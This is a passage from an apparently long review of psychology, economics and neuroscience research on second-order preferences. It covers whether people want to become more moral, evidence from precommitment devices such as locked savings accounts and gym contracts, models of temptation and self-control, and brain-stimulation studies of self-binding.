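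The conflict rating does not measure a second-order preference. *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012), a companion paper on the same week of data, defines conflict as "the perception that there is some reason not to enact the desire". One of its examples is wanting a nap during a tedious meeting. The person in the meeting has a reason to stay awake, but he may not mind being someone who likes naps. The question about resistance is closer to Frankfurt's second-order volition, since a person who resists a desire usually wants another one to win. But the person in the meeting may resist the nap only because his manager is watching.

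A low conflict rating is hard to interpret too. Frankfurt's willing addict would report no conflict, and his wanton might not either. Hofmann and colleagues also discuss the possibility that people with good self-control avoid temptation instead of fighting it. A former smoker who dislikes her craving so much that she stays away from bars may therefore report few conflicts.

The conflicting goals people named give a first hint of how much morality matters in these conflicts. Of the 7,573 goals, 1,489 were about academic achievement, 1,221 were about using time efficiently, and 117, or about 1.5 percent, were about moral integrity. The sample was mostly students, who naturally worry about studying, but the difference is very large.

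### Do people want to be more moral?

We might naturally expect second-order preferences to be more moral than first-order ones. Nadia gave her £300 to her brother but wished she were someone who gave to charity. If most people are like her, helping them become who they want to be would also make them better people.

The best-known test is Sun and Goodwin's *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020). They asked 800 people to rate their own personality traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. According to Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities*, the survey covered the five broad traits and a set of moral ones, including honesty, fairness, loyalty and purity. Each participant also nominated four people who knew them well, and 958 of these informants rated the participants' traits and said how much they wanted the participants to change.

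Participants wanted less change in moral traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. Sun and Goodwin found the same difference after accounting for how highly people already rated themselves. The difference was starker when participants had to choose their three most important changes. Reynolds reports that in one of the two groups surveyed, 48 percent chose becoming less anxious and 44 percent becoming less depressed, while only 9 percent chose becoming more compassionate and 3 percent becoming more moral in general.

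People usually want more of the traits they think they lack. Sun and Goodwin found that this pattern was weaker for moral traits, so people who rated themselves low on honesty were not much keener than others to become more honest. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) cites earlier research that found the opposite pattern for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. The higher people scored on it, the more they wanted to increase it, or the less they wanted to reduce it. In this respect, high scorers resemble Frankfurt's willing addict.

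The informants' answers are harder to explain. Friends and partners would benefit a lot if the participant became more honest, yet the informants also gave moral traits low priority, and they wanted smaller changes overall than the participants did. Reynolds suggests that the informants chose the changes most likely to make the participant happier. Another possible reason is that the participants picked their own informants, and few people would nominate someone they had treated badly.

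Gander and Wagner offer a different explanation for the low ranking of moral traits. They asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 "character strengths", traits that most cultures value. On average, people wanted to increase all 24. They most wanted to increase strengths such as bravery, perseverance, zest, self-regulation and hope, and were less interested in honesty, kindness, fairness and humility.

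The researchers then looked for features of a strength that predicted how much people wanted it. They estimated each strength's link to well-being from how closely people's scores on it matched their scores on a well-being questionnaire. For each standard deviation increase in this link, people's wish for change was 0.23 standard deviations stronger in the German-speaking sample and 0.11 stronger in the English-speaking one. The wish was weaker for strengths more closely tied to moral character, by 0.14 and 0.09. But the more moral strengths also tended to have weaker links to well-being. When Gander and Wagner considered all the features together, only the link to well-being still predicted people's wishes in both samples. In the English-speaking sample, the best predictor was how much people *believed* a strength would contribute to happiness.

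On this account, people look for changes that will make their lives go better, and moral traits seem less promising to them. They don't avoid moral improvement as such. One reason for caution is that the German speakers had signed up for a programme to increase their well-being, so one would expect them to choose traits with that in mind, although the English speakers had not signed up and showed the same pattern. The measure of moral character is also indirect, because it reflects which strengths people report when they consider themselves moral, and other people may call different strengths moral.

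The most recent work on the question is Sun and Berman's *What's In It for Me?* (2025). They tested several explanations in four studies with a total of 966 British participants. They asked how easy various traits would be to change, how central the traits were to who people are, how far people fell short on them, and what improving them would bring. According to a London Business School article about the research, also titled *What's in it for me?*, participants had to imagine having "changed one aspect of yourself enough that it makes a noticeable difference". The first study defined morality partly in terms of self-sacrifice. Sun and Berman worried that this made morality sound burdensome, so they left self-sacrifice out of the definition in the next study.

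Sun and Berman ruled out the idea that people see moral traits as harder to change, or as more or less central than other traits. Two explanations remained: people saw fewer faults in their own moral traits, and they expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and goals. They thought becoming more moral would make them better off, but by less than becoming more intelligent, more efficient or less anxious.

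People may be wrong about having so few moral faults. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* cites a survey of 187,957 people in 11 European countries, who said that words such as "honest" and "faithful" described them better than words such as "clever" and "wise". If someone has no wish to be more honest only because he overestimates his honesty, he is making the sort of factual error that Railton's informed advisor would correct. Leach and Iyer (2023) think that people's desire to see themselves as good and consistent can outweigh their wish to improve. Better information might therefore make people's second-order preferences more moral, but a survey of their present wishes can't show by how much.

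Some evidence points the other way. *Moral Migration* reports that most participants wanted to feel more concern for others, and that even more wanted to get better at seeing things from other people's point of view. People also readily name moral changes they would like to make when researchers ask an open question. PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) covers research that Sun and colleagues published that year, in which 954 visitors to a website about moral psychology described one change that would make them more moral. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, Sun says that the most common goal was to be more compassionate. Nearly half of respondents wanted to change mainly for their own sake, and 16 percent mainly for their immediate family. But the researchers asked specifically for a moral change,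 so the answers can't show how much people wanted one compared with, say, less anxiety.

The survey of desired attitudes is perhaps stronger evidence, although it wasn't designed to study moral improvement. About half of the 105 students wanted to feel more positive towards African Americans than they did, while only 36 percent wanted to feel more positive about exercise, a common target of self-improvement. The figure for African Americans is still 48 percent when based only on students' ideal ratings, leaving out what they felt they *ought* to think. This is one small sample, and some students may have given the answer they thought respectable. Still, students were asked directly about wanting a different attitude, and many wanted a fairer one.

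A common but weak wish to be more moral would explain these results. People say they want to be kinder and fairer when they don't have to give anything up, but choose other changes when they can pick only three. An AI system that helped its users become the people they wanted to be would probably make them calmer, more sociable and more productive, and perhaps slightly kinder. It could not rely on their second-order preferences to correct for selfishness. But none of these studies gave people a choice like Nadia's and then asked which of their motives they wanted to act on, so they leave Sen's meta-rankings largely untested.

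### Do people become who they want to be?

People's stated wishes to change their personalities carry some information, because they predict later change. *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020) pools the raw data from 12 studies in which 2,238 people stated their change goals and then had their personalities measured repeatedly. People with strong goals to become more extraverted or more emotionally stable gained about 0.16 standard deviations more over 16 weeks than people with average goals. For agreeableness and openness, the difference was about 0.05.

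These effects are small. A gain of 0.16 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about its 56th percentile, and a gain of 0.05 to about the 52nd. The wish to change also may not have caused the growth, since a new job or relationship could prompt both. The weakest results include agreeableness, the broad trait that includes compassion and is closest to morality. But sixteen weeks is a short time to change a personality, and even slow change in the wanted direction suggests that the wishes people reported were real.

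Desired attitudes also predict some behaviour. Wheeler and DeMarree describe an experiment in which people ordered a cup of coffee to taste and evaluate, and chose how much sweetener and creamer went in it. Those who liked coffee asked for fewer additives. Those who *wanted* to like coffee more asked for extra additives, especially if they felt committed to acquiring the taste. There was weaker evidence that the committed ones also drank more of the coffee. They were working on the preference itself, as Bruckner's account recommends.

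*Motivated Attitude Change*, from DeMarree's laboratory at the University at Buffalo, says that people sometimes succeed in changing their attitudes, but that the discrepancies between the attitudes they have and the ones they want often persist. Wheeler and DeMarree suggest two reasons. The thing itself may make the desired attitude hard to hold, as when someone who cares about animals tries a vegan cheese and finds that it tastes bad. A person's other commitments may also conflict, so that a liberal Catholic, for instance, will be at odds with one of her identities whatever she thinks about abortion.

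When people do change, they may also change in ways they didn't ask for. In *Moral Migration*, participants who wanted to become more empathic did so faster than their peers over 15 weeks. As their empathy grew, their moral views shifted towards those typical of liberals. Some of them may have welcomed that shift, but their wish for more empathy doesn't show that they wanted it.

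## What people reveal when they restrict their own choices

People can tell a researcher that they would like to want something without giving anything up, so economists have looked for people who give something up to keep an option away from themselves. Suppose that on Sunday Nadia hands a friend £50 and tells her to keep it if Nadia smokes before Friday. This is precommitment, which means removing or penalising one's own future option so as not to choose it later. A neighbour who smokes as much as Nadia but is happy to do so would never make this deal, because he could only lose money. Nadia's willingness to make it therefore shows a difference between them that their smoking records would not.

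Accepting the deal also distinguishes Frankfurt's unwilling addict from the willing addict and the wanton, neither of whom has any reason to pay for help against the craving. But refusing it doesn't rule out being an unwilling addict. Nadia might dislike her craving intensely and still refuse because she is sure she can stop without the deal, or because she expects to fail and lose the money. Accepting is also better evidence of a second-order volition than of a wish to be rid of the craving.

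### The value of a menu

A menu, in economics, is a set of options from which someone will choose later. In standard theory a menu is as good as the best thing on it, so taking something off can never help. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, allowed for people who are better off with less to choose from. They gave the value of a menu A as

V(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

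Here u, the commitment ranking, is how the person ranks the options when each is the only one she can have. The temptation ranking, v, describes her urges at the moment of choice. She picks the option with the highest u + v, a compromise between the two. The formula then subtracts the highest v on the menu, whether or not she chooses that option. If she resists the most tempting option, the difference between its v and the v of the option she picks is her cost of self-control.

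Gul and Pesendorfer use lunch as an example. Suppose that for a diner, a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 2. If only the salad is available, the menu is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5. If both are available, she still chooses the salad, because its u + v is 5 and the burger's is 4, but the temptation of the burger lowers the menu's value by 2, to 3. In the morning, she would therefore give up as much as 2 units of utility to have the burger removed. If the burger's v rises to 4, its total rises to 6, and she chooses it over the salad.

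| Menu | Value when the burger's v is 2 | Value when the burger's v is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 5 |
| Salad and burger | 3 (she eats the salad) | 2 (she eats the burger) |
| Burger only | 2 | 2 |

With the stronger craving, she would pay up to 3 to remove the burger. An even stronger craving would not raise that limit, because she loses only 3 by eating the burger instead of the salad.

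When the burger's v is 2, she eats salad every day whether or not the burger is on offer, so a record of her lunches would show no sign of conflict. Older models, which go back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, would not capture the conflict either. Strotz's chooser has one set of preferences in the morning and another at noon, and restricts the menu in the morning to prevent a different choice at noon. Someone who expects to choose the salad anyway therefore has no reason to restrict the menu. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model she does have a reason, because resisting the burger takes effort. Her ranking of the menus can also be used to test whether she expects to resist. If she ranks "salad only" above "both" and "both" above "burger only", she expects to resist with effort. If she ranks "both" level with "burger only", she expects to give in.

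Neither u nor v is a second-order preference, since each ranks lunches. Her ranking of menus comes closer, because it shows which of these two rankings she wants to protect from the other. But she may only want to save herself the effort of resisting temptation. In this model her preferences do not change between morning and noon, and she avoids temptation much as she might avoid a noisy restaurant. She can do this without disowning the craving or having any opinion about whether she should have it.

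The model also assumes that only the most tempting option matters. Formally, if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. Gul and Pesendorfer call this "set betweenness", and they acknowledge that temptations might instead add up. Someone who can resist a drawer of chocolate or a drawer of crisps may struggle to resist both together.

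### Savings, cigarettes, phones and groceries

In the best-known field study, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a Philippine bank to offer 842 current and former clients an account that locked their money away until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only distinctive feature. About 28 percent of the clients who heard the offer opened one. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone assigned to receive the offer than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about today than about the future were more likely to open an account, as one would expect if they were protecting themselves from their own later choices. But a locked account also protects savings from relatives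 who ask for money, and a client who wanted it for that reason has revealed nothing about her own desires.

In a 2010 study, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines something close to Nadia's deal. Those who accepted paid money into an account for six months and lost it if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11 percent signed up. Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who did not receive it. If the whole effect came from those who signed up, their chance of passing rose by roughly 27 points, which is a large increase. It is harder to tell what the 89 percent who declined wanted. Some presumably resembled Nadia's contented neighbour, but others may have wanted to quit and doubted that they could.

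In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They gave some of them an app for setting daily time limits on social media, web browsing and video. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so nobody could raise it in the moment. More than three-quarters of these people set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. Other participants received $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day during the paid period and were still using their phones 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after it ended. This lends some support to the premise that acting against an unwanted desire weakens it, although people may also have found other things to do with the time. The limits were free, so the study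 is clearer evidence that restrictions were popular than of what people would sacrifice for them.

People who accept restrictions aren't always the ones who need them. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2019) describes two home grocery delivery programmes in which customers chose food in advance and could change their order when it arrived. Many changed it. When offered the chance to make the advance order binding, about half of the customers accepted, but those who had changed their orders more were less likely to accept. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with larger self-control problems are less aware of them. If so, looking at who accepts restrictions will miss many of the people whose actions conflict most with their plans.

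Others accept a restriction that then doesn't help them. In John's *When Commitment Fails*, Philippine bank clients could commit to regular savings deposits and choose their own penalty for missing them. More than half of those who signed up defaulted. They may still have sincerely wanted to save, but their decision to sign up was a poor guide to whether the contract would help them.

### Paying not to be asked

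Laboratory experiments can apply Gul and Pesendorfer's test directly by offering whole menus. In a 2018 experiment by Séverine Toussaert, people were about to do a tedious paid task and could give up some of their earnings to read a distracting story instead. Beforehand they ranked three menus: no story, a choice of whether to read it, or the story for certain. *Temptation to Consume Information* (Roy-Chowdhury, 2023) reports that about a quarter preferred no story to having a choice, and having a choice to the story for certain. They wanted the story removed even though they expected to resist it, which Strotz's account does not explain.

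Roy-Chowdhury used the same design for information that people would rather not have. He recruited 673 American adults online and offered each a $4 bonus on top of $1.40 in base pay. For 15 percent of them, whom he called Donors, taking the bonus cut a charity donation by $15. Nobody knew who the Donors were, and 91 percent of participants took the money. A day or two later, when they could no longer change their choice, they could pay between $0.25 and $1 to open a virtual envelope and learn about its consequences.

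In the first session, participants ranked three options for the next session: no envelope, a choice about opening it, or an envelope that opened automatically. Roy-Chowdhury required anyone who claimed a strict preference between neighbouring options to confirm it by repeating a dull task with on-screen sliders. Even so, 49 percent ranked having no envelope above both other options. 12 percent were indifferent among all three, and 18 percent liked having the choice best.

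Roy-Chowdhury then gave half of the participants the choice, regardless of what they had asked for. Only 3 percent of those who had wanted to avoid temptation paid to open the envelope. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, so people who would resist can still benefit from avoiding the choice. Roy-Chowdhury used decision times to measure this difficulty. Participants who had offered more money to avoid the choice found it harder to turn down the information a day later, which we would not expect if their answers in the first session had been random.

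Of the participants who ranked no envelope first, the choice second and automatic opening last, 43 percent (about 16 percent of the whole sample) would pay something to keep their first option from changing places with their second. Their offers were small, averaging 20 cents, although the rules capped offers at 50 cents.

A less flattering explanation than temptation is that people restrict their choices to avoid guilt. Someone who has taken $4 and would rather not know whether a charity suffered may arrange not to be asked again, because she would feel guilty refusing to look. People can use precommitment against their better motives as well as their worse ones, just as Huck could endorse the wrong side of his conflict. A person's ranking of menus shows which side she wants to win, but we can't tell from it whether that side is the better one.

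### Contracts for more gym visits, and for fewer

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 1,248 gym members, is the most serious challenge to this evidence. Members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least a set number of times over the next four weeks. The conditional payment has no financial advantage, so someone who takes it seems to want the pressure to exercise. Many members took it, and they exercised more as a result. On the usual reading, this demonstrates demand for commitment.

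The researchers also offered the reverse contract, which paid only if people stayed below a set number of visits. About half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer, though hardly any gym members need help to stay away. Because the two contracts rewarded opposite behaviour, at least some people must have accepted contracts for reasons other than wanting to change their behaviour in the direction rewarded.

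Error alone could produce this pattern. A man with no self-control problem who thinks he has a 90 percent chance of meeting the target should refuse the condition, because it costs him 0.1 × $80 = $8 on average. But if he misjudges its value by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10, he will overestimate it by more than $8 about 21 percent of the time and accept. Mistakes among people like him don't cancel out, because none of them should accept, so every mistake that changes a decision adds someone who appears to want commitment. A yes-or-no offer can't show whether a person was close to indifferent. Misunderstanding would have a similar effect, for example if people took the offer as a recommendation or agreed because a contract sounds like a good thing.

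Carrera and colleagues also estimated how far people departed from their own plans and how aware they were of doing so. Neither was strongly related to whether people accepted a contract. The researchers then looked at members who had been given information that made them more aware of how much they overestimated their future attendance. If awareness of a self-control problem drives demand for commitment, demand should have risen, but it fell. One explanation is that people had accepted partly because they were too confident of meeting the target, and the contract looked worse once they saw that they might fail and lose $80. The researchers estimated that offering such contracts left people worse off on average, even though it increased their attendance.

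This seriously weakens the case for reading second-order preferences from behaviour. Nadia's £50 was supposed to be better evidence than her words because it cost her something. If people like her would also hand over £50 on condition that they smoke *more*, the payment shows little about which desire she sides with. Some people may still want restrictions. Half of those who took the contract for more visits turned down the contract for fewer, though even they must include some who accepted the first by mistake.

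### Does demand depend on how researchers ask?

Roy-Chowdhury's results partly answer this objection. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, and his 49 percent gave one of two of these rankings, which random ranking would produce about 15 percent of the time. Only 7 percent of participants ranked automatic opening first, so far fewer wanted to restrict themselves in the other direction. But each participant gave only one ranking, so the study couldn't detect contradictions like those of the gym members. The link between people's offers of money and their later difficulty in refusing is better evidence, because it connects the stated preference with something else the theory predicts.

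Participants may also accept restrictions to please the researcher. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed evidence from across experimental economics and concluded that this effect is probably limited and that good design usually deals with it. Their conclusion makes a wish to please a less likely explanation for the gym results, but it doesn't make error or confusion less likely.

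Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, collected more than 50 economic studies in which people could restrict their own choices with real consequences. The share who chose a restriction ranged from the 11 percent of smokers in the Philippines to 93 percent of Kenyan dairy farmers, who could choose to receive their milk money monthly instead of daily. Farmers and smokers face different problems, which explains some of this variation, but the share also seemed to differ with the method. It was generally highest when people ranked menus, lower when they chose directly between a restricted and an unrestricted option, and lowest when they put a price on the restriction. Toussaert's quarter and Roy-Chowdhury's 49 percent both came from rankings, so they may be on the high side. However, the method may not explain the difference, since researchers who use different methods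 also tend to study different people and restrictions.

Suchy and Toussaert designed an experiment to isolate the effect of the elicitation method. Participants about to spend five days on a diet low in meat and carbohydrates consider seven versions of a food-ordering website, which differ only in the kinds of meal they show. Each person ranks the versions, prices them and chooses between pairs, then repeats all three tasks. The same person can ask for a smaller menu in one comparison and a larger one in another, or say she doesn't mind. A person answering at random would appear to want the smaller menu in about 4 of the 12 relevant comparisons, so only demand above that level counts as evidence. Half of the participants then order real meals, which gives them a reason to answer carefully.

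The trial took place in November 2024, with a target of 200 participants. Its registry entry still listed no results in August 2025, so it is still unclear whether the same people want the same restrictions under all three methods.

Even a clear disagreement between methods could have more than one explanation. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) studies a similar problem in attitudes to risk, where people's choices between gambles often conflict with the prices they put on them. Any test of whether preferences are stable depends on assumptions about how people differ and how they make errors, so a failed test may mean that the preferences are unstable or that the assumptions are wrong. The paper recommends using several methods together. For precommitment, that would mean trusting a person's wish for a restriction more if it holds up when the question changes,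 when they are asked again and when they are offered the opposite restriction. None of the field studies above used all three checks.

### Pride, guilt and the option left on the menu

Suppose future experiments remove the errors. A preference for a smaller menu would still mix two things, what a person wants to have and how she wants to choose. Ji tries to separate them. In his model, the thing that someone evaluates is an act of choosing, written (x, A): taking x while giving up everything else on menu A. Its value is

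V(x, A) = w(x) − w(r(A))

The function w describes the preference the person thinks she ideally ought to have. Ji calls this function v, but w avoids confusion with Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation ranking. The person judges her choice against r(A), a reference option from the menu. A positive value is something like pride, and a negative one is something like guilt or disappointment.

In Ji's model, choosing the only available option is worth exactly zero, because x and r(A) are then the same. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a salad is worth 5 and a burger 2 when each is the only option. In Ji's, both are worth zero, because the chooser gave nothing up. He illustrates the idea with an investor who wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when she could have had $30. The second got more money, but the first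 showed the preference the investor is looking for.

What a person thinks of restrictions then depends on her reference option. Let w be 5 for the salad and 2 for the burger, and suppose she compares her choice with either the best or the worst thing on the menu:

| Act of choosing | Compared with the best option | Compared with the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, when both are available | 0 | +3 |
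| Burger, when both are available | −3 | 0 |
| Either one, when it is the only option | 0 | 0 |

Ji calls the attitude in the middle column pure paternalism. A person with this attitude can feel guilt but not pride, so she would rather not have the burger on the menu if there is any chance she will eat it. The last column shows pure libertarianism. A person with this attitude can feel pride but not guilt, so she wants the burger on the menu so that she can turn it down. Both people think they should prefer salad, but only the paternalist would pay to have the burger removed.

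This is another reason not to assume that people who refuse to commit are satisfied with their desires. Nadia may keep a packet of cigarettes in the kitchen because she wants to quit by her own effort, and hiding the packet would spoil the achievement. A measure based on precommitment would not distinguish her from a neighbour who is content to smoke.

Ji also describes a mixed attitude that can leave a person better off without the best option on a menu. Suppose a man must divide money between himself and a stranger. He can take £5 each, or £6 for himself and £1 for the stranger. He expects himself to be selfish, so he would be proud of choosing the equal split. If he is also offered a division that gives him £6.10 and the stranger £5.10, he would take it because it is better for both of them, but he would feel no pride because it involves no sacrifice. If the extra money matters less to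 him than the pride, he may be better off without the third option. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, nobody pays to remove an option that is best by both u and v, so evidence of people doing this would favour Ji's account.

Ji's model is theoretical, and he reports no experiment testing it. In one test he proposes, which does not use menus, a person who will receive money from someone else sees how each candidate treated other people and then picks who will divide the money. Her ranking of the candidates is a ranking of their preferences, and researchers could check it against Ji's axioms. It would be a preference about preferences, but a self-interested one about other people's, and it would not show whether she takes pride in her own choices. Ji can also extend his model from single acts of choosing to rankings of complete orderings, which brings it closer to Sen's meta-rankings, but this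 extension has not been tested either.

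## What brain studies can and cannot show

Neuroscientists have learned a good deal about how brains produce desire and pleasure, and a little about what happens when people bind themselves, but it is much less clear that they have learned anything about second-order preferences. The appeal of brain research is that it might not depend on what people say in surveys or accept in contracts, either of which can mislead. If Nadia disapproves of her craving and her neighbour is content with his, something in their brains presumably differs, and a scanner might detect it whatever they say or sign.

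### Wanting, liking and approving

People usually want what they expect to enjoy, but the brain seems to produce desire and enjoyment separately. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) uses "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a pull towards a reward or a cue for it, such as the smell of smoke. This pull depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. "Liking" is the pleasure of the reward itself. In rats, injecting opioids and certain other substances into spots about a cubic millimetre in size can double or triple signs of pleasure at a sweet taste. Dopamine never has this effect. The same injections just outside those spots make the animals "want" the reward more without "liking" it more. As evidence from people, Berridge cites cocaine addicts who chose the drug over salt water even when the dose was too low for them to feel.

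In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that drugs can make the dopamine system of vulnerable people oversensitive for a long time, increasing "wanting" but not "liking". Other scientists doubt that the two are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) presents Edmund Rolls's theory that a single specification of a goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels when it gets the reward.

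Berridge also distinguishes "wanting" from ordinary, cognitive desire, which depends on memories and expectations about what an action will bring. Nadia's plan to run ten kilometres in the spring is a cognitive desire. When it conflicts with her "wanting" for a cigarette, the conflict is between two first-order desires, and even Frankfurt's wanton could have it.

Approving of a want seems to be yet another thing. Berridge describes a man in Germany who had an electrode implanted in a part of his brain that receives dopamine. When doctors first switched it on, he remarked that he had never visited Cologne's cathedral and planned to go. He went the day after the operation, apparently with no objection to this new desire. Someone whose electrode made her crave cigarettes might object strongly, even though it had affected her dopamine system in the same way.

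Approval could be an additional process in the brain, or it could be ordinary valuation applied to oneself as a person who wants cigarettes. The second possibility fits Bruckner's account well.

### What the instruments measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the oxygen-rich blood that flows into brain tissue in the few seconds after it becomes active. It doesn't record thoughts or the firing of nerve cells. In the best-known experiment on precommitment, the scanner took an image every two seconds and divided it into blocks of about 16 cubic millimetres, each holding hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. When researchers report that a region was "active", they mean that its signal was reliably higher in one task than in another, so the result depends heavily on which tasks they compare.

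A scan can show that brain activity and behaviour are correlated, but not that one causes the other. To test for a cause, researchers can pass a weak current through the scalp. Direct current makes the cells underneath slightly more or less ready to fire, depending on its direction. With alternating current, researchers try to strengthen a natural brain rhythm of the same frequency. They compare both types with sham stimulation, which stops after a few seconds but causes much the same tingling at the start. The method is imprecise because a typical electrode measures five centimetres by seven and the current spreads beyond it.

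### Four ways to wait for a picture

For *Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013), heterosexual men rated 400 photographs of women in lingerie or swimwear. The researchers divided the pictures each man liked into a better half and a lesser half. On every trial he could see a lesser picture at once or a better one after about 4, 7 or 10 seconds. Each trial lasted 19 seconds whatever he did, so he couldn't finish sooner by being impatient, and he always did best by waiting. The men faced this choice in four tasks with the same rewards and delays:

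| Task | What he does first | Can he take the lesser picture while he waits? |
|---|---|---|
| Willpower | Presses a key to start waiting | Yes |
| Choice | Chooses a picture | No |
| Precommitment | Decides whether to remove the lesser picture | Only if he didn't remove it |
| Opt-out | Chooses a picture | Yes |

Fifty-eight men in Cambridge did the tasks at a keyboard, and 20 in Amsterdam did them in a scanner. In the opt-out task, some men chose to wait and then gave up, especially when the delay was long, so the lesser pictures tempted them. Both groups got the better picture more often in the precommitment task than in the willpower or opt-out tasks. The Cambridge men also got it more often in the precommitment task than in the choice task, but in the Amsterdam group that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

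The main brain comparison was between a binding decision to wait (in the precommitment task) and one the man could still reverse (in the opt-out task). In the trials compared, he ended up with a better picture either way. The lateral frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, was more active during the binding decision but showed no detectable increase while men were merely resisting the lesser picture. Other regions were active during resistance, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, further back on the side of the frontal lobe. During binding decisions, frontopolar activity was more closely coordinated with activity in some of these other regions. Crockett and colleagues suggest that the frontopolar cortex directs these regions according to how much a person stands to gain from binding himself.

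The comparison shows that binding decisions differ from reversible ones, but not why a man bound himself. He might have disapproved of his impatience, expected to give in, or just wanted the better picture with less fuss.

Crockett and colleagues also report that more impulsive men gained more from precommitment, with correlations of 0.62 in Cambridge and 0.50 in Amsterdam. Some of this correlation arises because both measures use results from the willpower task. They measured impulsiveness by how often a man took the lesser picture in that task, and his gain by comparing the precommitment task with the average of the other three, including the willpower task. A man who happened to do badly in the willpower task would therefore score higher on both.

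### Knowing what one will want

People who restrict their own future choices usually have some idea of what they would otherwise do. Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues studied this self-knowledge, which psychologists call metacognition, in 37 people (*Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making*, 2021). Each person received stimulation at the front of the head at 5 Hz (cycles per second), which the researchers expected to improve metacognition. The same people also received 80 Hz stimulation and sham stimulation for comparison.

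In one task, participants chose between up to 10 Swiss francs today and 10 francs after a delay of up to 180 days, then rated their confidence that they had chosen well. From these choices the researchers estimated how steeply each person discounted the future, using

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D the delay in days and k the person's impatience. For someone with k = 0.01, 10 francs in 20 days is worth about 8.3 francs now. Choosing between that and 8 francs today is hard for her, while choosing between that and 3 francs is easy. If she knows her own preferences well, she will be less confident about the hard choice.

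Another task offered precommitment with real consequences. A participant could commit to 10 francs in 68 days, or wait 28 days and then choose between 7 francs at once and 10 francs 40 days later. Suppose her k is 0.013:

| | 7 francs | 10 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her today | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Value to her in 28 days | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Today she prefers the 10 francs, but in 28 days she will prefer the 7. If she knows this and wants to follow today's preference, she should commit to the 10 francs now.

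With 5 Hz stimulation, people's confidence matched the strength of their preferences better than it did with 80 Hz or sham stimulation. Their choices to commit also depended more on the risk that their preference would reverse. Their impatience and average confidence did not detectably change. People whose confidence better matched the strength of their preferences also responded more to the risk of reversal (correlation 0.61).

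The result is clearer for confidence than for commitment. For commitment, the estimated advantage of 5 Hz over sham stimulation was 2.05, with a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 6.24, which barely excludes zero. Stimulation at 5 Hz showed an advantage over 80 Hz only when the researchers accounted for how strongly people preferred the later reward at the time. Soutschek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not stimulate a different brain region for comparison and that the current may have reached neighbouring areas.

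Knowing one's preferences is different from having preferences about them. Nadia could correctly predict every cigarette she will smoke this year and not mind any of them. The commitment task comes closer to showing a meta-preference, because a participant who commits makes sure she will act on today's ranking rather than next month's. But she may have decided only that she wanted 10 francs, without thinking about her rankings at all.

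Soutschek and others (2017) found that stimulating the frontopolar cortex with direct current made people more willing to commit to better pictures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) over the Frontopolar Cortex (FPC)*, tried this with money and 270 students. Stimulation had no detectable effect when commitment was binding. When people could cancel their commitment at no cost, current intended to *reduce* activity made them less likely to commit. Current intended to increase activity seemed to have the opposite effect, but that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

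A commitment that anyone can cancel for free isn't precommitment in the usual sense. Kapetaniou and Soutschek, in *Beyond impulse control* (2025), still count Wang's study as a replication of the link between the frontopolar cortex and precommitment. That seems generous, since the 2017 effect was on binding commitments, and Wang and colleagues found no effect on those. They suggest that decisions about money depend more on other parts of the brain, which may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results.

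### Binding oneself without a struggle

A common view is that people precommit because they expect their willpower to fail. *Conquering the inner couch potato* (Studer, Koch and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this with 58 men and the same kind of pictures. To get a better picture, a man had to squeeze a hand grip 2, 4 or 6 times with at least half his full strength. In a separate task he had to wait, as in Crockett's experiment. On half of the trials he could first remove the lesser picture.

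The men removed it on 52 percent of those trials in the squeezing task and 49 percent in the waiting task. Precommitment helped a little. In the squeezing task, they got the better picture on 83 percent of trials when they could precommit and 79 percent when they could not. In the waiting task, the figures were 77 and 71 percent. But there were hardly any failures of willpower to prevent, since without precommitment the men abandoned a better picture they had already chosen on only 0.5 percent of squeezing trials and 1.7 percent of waiting trials.

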